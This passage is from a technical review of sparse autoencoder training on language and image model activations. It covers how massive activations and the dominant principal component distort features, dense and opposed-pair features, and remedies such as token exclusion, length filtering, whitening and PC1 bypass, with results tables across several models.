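Researchers can also study what long vectors contain by training a separate SAE on them, so that they don't compete with ordinary tokens. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) did this for layer 8 of DINOv2-small, an image model, in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. They trained one SAE on the 2.37% of image patches with the longest vectors and another on the register tokens from a version of the model with registers. Most of the features from long patches responded to background and texture, while the register features responded to objects and other high-level concepts.

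To measure importance, Varma and colleagues set the five most active features to zero and compared the model's later representations with the originals. Cosine similarity fell by 48.17% for register features and by 0.31% for features of long patches. But zeroing the five least active register features lowered it by 47.05%, so the drop is weak evidence of what any particular feature means. They attribute the drop to disrupting the registers as a whole.

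This small model may also have no extreme patches. The 2.37% share comes from earlier work on high-norm patches, which emerged as DINOv2 models grew larger. Selecting a fixed share always returns some patches, even if their vectors are only slightly longer than the rest.

### Features that fire on many tokens

Features that respond to length or position can fire very often, since every token has both. SAEs are supposed to produce features that fire rarely, but many contain some that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and argue that most dense features reflect something real in the model. ("Latent" is another word for an SAE feature.)

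Their main experiment used layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had very few dense features. When they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared again. The results were the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense features. Dense features therefore result from the activations rather than from insufficient training.

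Dense features also tend to come in opposed pairs. ReLU allows only positive activations, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, one for each direction along the same line. To find such pairs, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues gave each feature the score

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\;\cos\!\big(w^{\text{enc}}_i, w^{\text{enc}}_j\big)\cdot\cos\!\big(w^{\text{dec}}_i, w^{\text{dec}}_j\big).$$

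Two features with an encoder cosine of −0.97 and a decoder cosine of −0.96 score 0.93, the product of the two cosines. Two nearly identical features would also score close to 1, but the SAEs contained no such duplicates. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in GPT-2 and Gemma, and in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs.

### Six kinds of dense feature

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues then sorted the dense features of the Gemma Scope SAEs into six classes:

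- Position features follow the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. A feature belongs here if the rank correlation between that distance and the token's value along its decoder direction exceeds 0.4, ignoring sign.
- Context-binding features stay on for long stretches and follow the current topic, whatever it is in that text.
- Nullspace features lie largely in directions that hardly affect the scores of next tokens directly.
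- Alphabet features raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a certain letter. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R.
- Meaningful-word features depend on a token's part of speech.
- PCA features lie almost entirely within the leading principal components.

Sentence and paragraph features occur mostly before layer 10, and context-binding features in the middle layers. The number of dense features rises sharply just before the model's output.

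The context-binding class is the most surprising, because one of these features can mean different things in different texts. One opposed pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues pushed the model towards one feature of a pair and had another language model judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the most successful pairs, the judge was undecided in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The features may track the current topic, but they could also represent a general property that is hard to put into words.

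Nullspace features show that a feature can matter even if its top tokens make no sense. At layer 25, 0.4% of all features lie at least partly in the nullspace by the paper's cut-off, but they make up 40% of the dense features. Removing one such feature's direction made the model's predictions more confident. Holding RMSNorm's scale factor fixed shrank this effect considerably, so the direction works largely by rescaling the rest of the vector. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 0 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 0.96. If a larger nullspace component makes RMSNorm halve all the scores, that probability falls to 0.79, even though the component doesn't directly favour any token.

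### Dense features and seed artefacts

The retraining experiment in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* can't distinguish a real feature from a seed artefact. Despite the paper's title, the experiment is therefore compatible with the finding that many PC1-aligned features are accidents of the random seed. Removing PC1 before training also eliminates the features that tile it, even though those features almost never recur between runs. Both results show that a direction or subspace in the activations gives rise to the features, but not that an SAE must divide it up in one particular way.

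Whether features fire together is a more useful sign of tiling than whether they form opposed pairs. Tiles fire at the same time and depend on each other for cancellation, while the two features in a pair along a single line fire at different times, so removing one doesn't break any cancellation. Opposed pairs can appear in both cases. In Delisle and Tan's proof of tiling, the SAE represents positive and negative values along PC1 with four features that form two opposed pairs, though none of the four points along PC1.

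The two papers' findings are consistent for Gemma-2-2B. Delisle and Tan found two features strongly aligned with PC1 in that model, and both recur in every run. They may be one of the opposed pairs. However, Gemma-2-2B's most important features are mostly reproducible, so its PC1-aligned features are a poor guide to those in Qwen or GPT-2.

Dense features that are also seed artefacts are most likely to occur in Qwen-2.5-7B. About 106 of its live features are at least slightly aligned with PC1, and on average 27 of them fire on each ordinary token. Each therefore fires on about a quarter of ordinary tokens on average, well above the 10% cut-off for a dense feature. In GPT-2, the equivalent figure is about 4%, so most of these features are not dense. Training several SAEs on Qwen with different seeds and measuring how often each dense feature recurs would show which are reproducible and which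 are only one of many ways to rebuild PC1.

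## Changing the autoencoder's input or the model itself

Penalising large activations or ranking features differently leaves the extreme values in the SAE's input. Researchers can also remove them before training, or study a model that produces fewer of them. The table compares the ways of changing the input:

| Change | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centring | A constant offset | Rare spikes | None when the SAE runs |
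| Leaving out chosen tokens | Spikes at those tokens | Spikes elsewhere, offsets | No features for those tokens |
| Filtering by length | The longest vectors | Offsets | Very poor reconstruction of those vectors |
| One scale factor | Differences in scale between layers | Offsets and spikes | None |
| Normalising each vector | Differences in length between tokens | Offsets | Length has to be stored separately |
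| Reading after a normalisation layer | Coordinates with a small gain | Everything with a larger gain | The SAE describes one block's input, not the stream |
| Whitening | Differences in variance between directions | Correlations beyond variance | Less of the total variance explained |
| PC1 bypass | PC1 | All other directions | One extra number per token, and PC1 has no features |

### Leaving out tokens

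If massive activations occur only at known tokens, the SAE can train on all the others. Delisle and Tan tested this on contexts of up to 128 tokens by recalculating $w_1$, PC1's share of the variance, after leaving tokens out.

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
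| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Leaving out the first position solves the problem in GPT-2, and in Llama as long as the tokenizer adds a start token. It hardly helps in Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B, where later tokens also have extreme vectors. In Gemma-2-2B, leaving out special tokens works much better than leaving out the first position, possibly because padding moved some start tokens to later positions. Identifying start tokens by the token itself rather than by position is therefore safer.

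Delisle and Tan also trained GPT-2 SAEs without the first position. About 40% of the 50 most important features then had a match in another training run, close to the 38% for all live features. The share for the top 50 was 5.5% with standard training and 65% with PC1 bypass.

An SAE can't be trusted on tokens that were excluded from its training. Someone who splices its reconstructions into the model can avoid this problem by keeping the original vectors at those positions. Leaving out the start token loses little in Llama, because its vector is the same in every text.

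### Filtering by length

A filter on vector length also catches extreme tokens later in the text. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the paper on Alibaba's SAEs, describes such a filter as a way to stabilise training but does not specify the cut-off. It reports that extreme vectors are most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token.

Delisle and Tan tested a cut-off of ten times the median length. For GPT-2, they scored the SAEs on all tokens and on ordinary tokens, meaning those below the cut-off:

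| GPT-2 SAE | Total FVU, all tokens | Content FVU, all tokens | Total FVU, ordinary tokens | Content FVU, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.004 | 0.137 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Trained on filtered data | 3.533 | 76.873 | 0.093 | 0.134 |

The filtered SAE is slightly better than the standard one on ordinary tokens, but over all tokens its squared error is 3.5 times that of always predicting the mean. Splicing it in at every token gives GPT-2 a loss of 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAE. A likely reason is that a feature's activation grows with the length of the input vector, so features trained only on ordinary tokens activate far too strongly on a very long one.

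Filtering also changes which mean to subtract, because the overall mean leaves ordinary tokens with an offset. If a share $p$ of tokens is extreme, and ordinary tokens hardly vary along PC1 but their scores still use the overall mean, the ratio of content FVU to total FVU among them should be about

$$1+\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{w_1}{1-w_1}.$$

This calculation gives a ratio of 1.4 for GPT-2 and about 17 for Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with measured ratios of 1.4 and 21. By the same calculation, a constant offset accounts for most of the 95% of variance that PC1 seems to hold among Qwen's ordinary tokens. Recomputing the mean after filtering would remove this offset.

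In Qwen-2.5-7B, filtering made the SAE worse on ordinary tokens, where its content FVU was 0.343 compared with 0.278 for the standard SAE. The offset alone doesn't explain this, because the standard SAE was trained with the same offset.

### Rescaling and normalising

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) multiply all activations at each layer by one number, chosen so that the vectors' average length is $\sqrt d$. This lets them use the same learning rate at every layer. After training, they build the factor into the SAE's weights. Multiplying all activations by the same number cannot change $\gamma$, $w_1$ or FVU.

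Their formula for explained variance divides the squared error by $\lVert x\rVert^2$, the squared distance from zero, instead of the squared distance from the mean. On the earlier made-up data, where every token has an offset of 3,000, an SAE that always outputs the mean would score 99.96% by this formula and 0% by the usual one.

Scaling each vector to length one stops long vectors from dominating the loss, but a constant offset remains. On the protein model ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that LayerNorm lowered the share of dead features from about 75% to 20%, but the SAE captured fewer biological concepts than one trained without LayerNorm.

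Normalising each vector can also make long vectors harder to restore. A 1% error on a vector of length 3,000 becomes an error of length 30 when the vector is scaled back to its original length. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan subtracted each vector's mean coordinate value from its coordinates, then scaled the result to length one. Content FVU rose from 0.32 to 0.47, and the model's loss when using the reconstruction rose from 2.50 to 2.66. The effect was small in GPT-2.

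A model's own normalisation layer can remove an outlier dimension if its gain there is small. OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes a birdsong model in which one coordinate was above 2,500 at every token. About 80% of SAE features were dead from the start, until the group used activations from after a normalisation layer whose gain for that coordinate was near zero. Centring alone might not have been enough, because the coordinate ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625 while the others mostly stayed between −10 and 10. But an SAE trained on activations from after normalisation can only replace the input of one block, and the next block's gains may differ.

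### Whitening

Whitening gives every direction the same variance. If the columns of $E$ are the principal components and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds their variances, the whitened vector is

$$y = D^{-1/2}E^\top(x-\mu).$$

In the earlier spike data, the variance is 69,763 along the extreme direction and 36 along each ordinary direction. After whitening, the variance is 1 along all of them.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with two SAE sizes and several sparsity levels. The table shows averages over both models:

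| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 81.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy of the best single feature | 75.7% | 81.2% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| Removal of spurious correlations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Selective removal of a concept | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Single-feature accuracy rose by about 5.5 points for both designs, which is the strongest result. The last two measures improved significantly only for ReLU. The paper's headline gain of 372% is a rise from 0.021 to 0.098, still below the score of a TopK SAE without whitening.

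Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening makes reconstruction worse because it gives equal importance to all directions, including noise. But they convert the SAE's output back to the original space before computing the loss, so the loss still gives far more weight to high-variance directions. Whitening does change the encoder's input and the space in which sparsity applies, and these changes could be enough to explain both the better features and the worse reconstruction.

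Delisle and Tan whitened Qwen-2.5-7B's activations by dividing each principal component by $\sqrt{\lambda_i+\epsilon}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the component's variance and $\epsilon = 10^{-4}\lambda_1$. Only 0.112% of the variance lies outside PC1, so at most 11 other components can have a variance above $\epsilon$. The divisors for the rest differ by a factor of at most 1.4. Whitening therefore mostly shrinks PC1, which would explain why it reduced content FVU about as much (39%) as removing PC1 did (38%).

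### Bypassing PC1

PC1 bypass removes only the dominant direction and restores it exactly afterwards. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the mean $\mu$ and the direction of PC1, $v_1$, from a sample of activations.
2. For each activation $x$, store its value along PC1, $c = v_1^\top(x-\mu)$.
3. Train the SAE on the remainder, $r = x-\mu-c\,v_1$.
4. When using the SAE, return $\hat x = \mu + \mathrm{SAE}(r) + c\,v_1$.

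The language model still receives the value along PC1 that its attention sinks depend on, but the SAE doesn't have to reconstruct that value from features. If a token's activation has a value of 3,000 along PC1 and an ordinary part with a norm of 60, the SAE receives only the ordinary part.

Delisle and Tan compared bypass with standard TopK SAEs. "Damage" in the table is the rise in the language model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

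| Model | Top 50 with a match, standard | Top 50 with a match, bypass | Reduction in content FVU | Reduction in damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 99.5% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73.0% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0% | 95.5% | 1.9% | 10.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 13.0% | 83.0% | 1.4% | 7.8% |
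| Pythia-70M | 47.5% | 81.0% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 93.5% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 94.5% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

The most important features became much more reproducible in every model where they had been unstable. Reconstruction improved greatly only in Qwen. The damage figures come from one training seed per model, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Part of the small gain in other models comes from bypass storing an extra number. To compensate, Delisle and Tan reduced the SAE's budget from 64 to 63 features. Bypass then kept 99% of its gain in Qwen but only 75% in GPT-2 and 68% in Gemma-2-2B.

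In Qwen, two-thirds of the reduction in error comes from the 1.9% of tokens with very long vectors. Most of the rest probably comes from freeing the roughly 27 features per ordinary token that a standard SAE uses for PC1-aligned directions. GPT-2's SAEs use only about three such features on an ordinary token, so bypass can improve them less.

Removing one component seems to be enough. In a smaller experiment on Pythia-160M, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 4% to 86% after removing PC1. Removing two to 50 components gave 74–90%, with no clear trend.

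Bypass also helps crosscoders, which are SAEs that use one set of features to reconstruct two sets of activations, such as those from two layers. In four tests on Pythia-1.4B, it raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 2–4% to 83–93% and lowered content FVU by 21–31%. Removing a random direction did not have this effect on the top features.

### Whether the features become more useful

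More reproducible features aren't necessarily easier to interpret. Delisle and Tan repeated their automated description test on SAEs trained with bypass. The table gives the AUROC for the 100 most important features, with Qwen2.5-32B writing the descriptions:

| Model | Standard | Bypass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 | 0.727 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.566 | 0.737 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.568 | 0.757 |
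| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 | 0.722 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.761 | 0.768 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 | 0.742 |

The first five models also improved when the two language models swapped roles, though by less. But in these models, bypass mostly brings the top features' scores closer to those of randomly chosen features. The randomly chosen features scored 0.74–0.82 with bypass and about the same without it, so the typical feature is no easier to describe than before.

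Llama's lower score is not clearly a loss, because bypass removes the need for its many redundant start-token features.

The predictions were also easy because the inactive examples were random text. A harder version used inactive examples from text where a similar feature fires. In this version, when Mistral wrote the descriptions, bypass slightly lowered the score for GPT-2's top features, from 0.629 to 0.619, and for Qwen's, from 0.625 to 0.621.

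Bypass hardly changed how well features predict labels such as sentiment or news topic. With 20 features averaged over each text, mean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. In a variant that used only the last token, accuracy in Pythia-160M rose from 55.9% to 61.8%, but most other models had no such gain.

Whitening and bypass may therefore help for different reasons. Whitening made the best single feature 5.5 points more accurate on average across Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Bypass lowered single-feature accuracy by 0.1 points in Pythia-160M and 0.7 in Gemma-2-2B. The tasks and layers differed, but if the comparison holds, most of whitening's benefit must come from directions other than PC1.

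Bypass also did not clearly improve steering more than excluding PC1-aligned features from the ranking did. In the verb-switching task, bypass succeeded in 37.5% of cases in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 31.9% for exclusion, but it did slightly worse than exclusion in GPT-2 and Qwen. Retraining is probably not worthwhile for someone who already has an SAE and only wants better features to steer with.

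### What released suites do

The main public collections use at least one of these changes. Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope leave out start and end tokens, OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs normalise each vector, and Qwen-Scope filters vectors by length. Users have to apply the same changes before encoding, which is difficult for Qwen-Scope without knowing the cut-off. Delisle and Tan found that cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length removed the same 0.8% of tokens at two layers of Qwen3-8B. At layer 30, the cut-off of 20 times the median removed none, and $w_1$ stayed at 75%.

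How much this matters depends on the application. To compare benchmarks, *Qwen-Scope* uses the features at the last token of each question, which will rarely have an extreme vector. Splicing the reconstruction into every position would cause much larger errors.

### Models with fewer extreme values

Image models offer the clearest test of what happens when the model itself changes. DINOv2 has a version trained with register tokens, which can hold the information that the original model stores in a few patches with very long vectors. Researchers can also add a register to a finished model and redirect the output of the responsible neurons to it. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the patches of DINOv2-base with each approach:

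| Version | $w_1$ | Longest vector / median | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 96.2% | 57.2 | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 1.7 | 0.428 | 0.441 |
| Register added later, 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 2.3 | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Register added later, 2 neurons redirected | 75.7% | 18.6 | 0.085 | 0.349 |

Registers bring total FVU close to content FVU, but content FVU rises from 0.34 to 0.44, so the SAE does not reconstruct the patches better. Content FVU may have risen because the extreme patches also added variance outside PC1 that was easy to reconstruct.

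Registers didn't make features more reproducible overall either. They lowered the share of all live features with a match in another run from 29% to 16%, and PC1 bypass lowered it from 29% to 17%. These SAEs were trained on only 512 images, so a larger experiment might give different results.

For language models, the closest equivalents are GPT-OSS, with its built-in sink, and Qwen3-Next, with its gated attention. Apparently no published study has examined whether SAEs for either model avoid the problems caused by massive activations. Both models still have outlier dimensions, so an offset could kill features in their SAEs even if $w_1$ is low.

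*Qwen-Scope* also includes SAEs for four Qwen3.5 models. It found extreme vectors most often in two Qwen3 models, so these vectors may be less common in Qwen3.5. Measuring $w_1$ and content FVU for both series would show whether the Qwen3.5 models also cause less distortion.

### Choosing a remedy

For an existing SAE, reporting content FVU and excluding PC1-aligned features from the importance ranking is usually enough. For a new SAE, the results above suggest the following steps. The cut-offs are rough, and no study has tested the whole procedure.

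1. Collect about 50,000 activations with the tokenizer settings and context length that the SAE will use. Compute $w_1$ with all tokens, then without the first position and special tokens.
2. If leaving those tokens out brings $w_1$ below about 10%, exclude them from training and scoring. Keep their original vectors when splicing in the reconstruction.
3. If $w_1$ stays above about 90%, use PC1 bypass. Between these values, a standard SAE may be good enough, since Gemma-2's top features were mostly reproducible with a $w_1$ of 69–78%.
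4. Scale the remaining vectors to the same length and compute $\gamma$. Starting the SAE's bias at the geometric median costs almost nothing, so it is a sensible default. With TopK it becomes essential once $\gamma$ is above about 2, where most features would otherwise start out dead.
5. Compute the effective rank of the centred vectors. If it is below about 2% of the number of coordinates, count the dead features in an untrained SAE with its bias at the centre. Whiten the activations if many features are still dead.
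6. Score the trained SAE by content FVU and by the rise in the model's loss, both on all tokens and on ordinary tokens. Report $w_1$, the context length and any excluded tokens with the scores.
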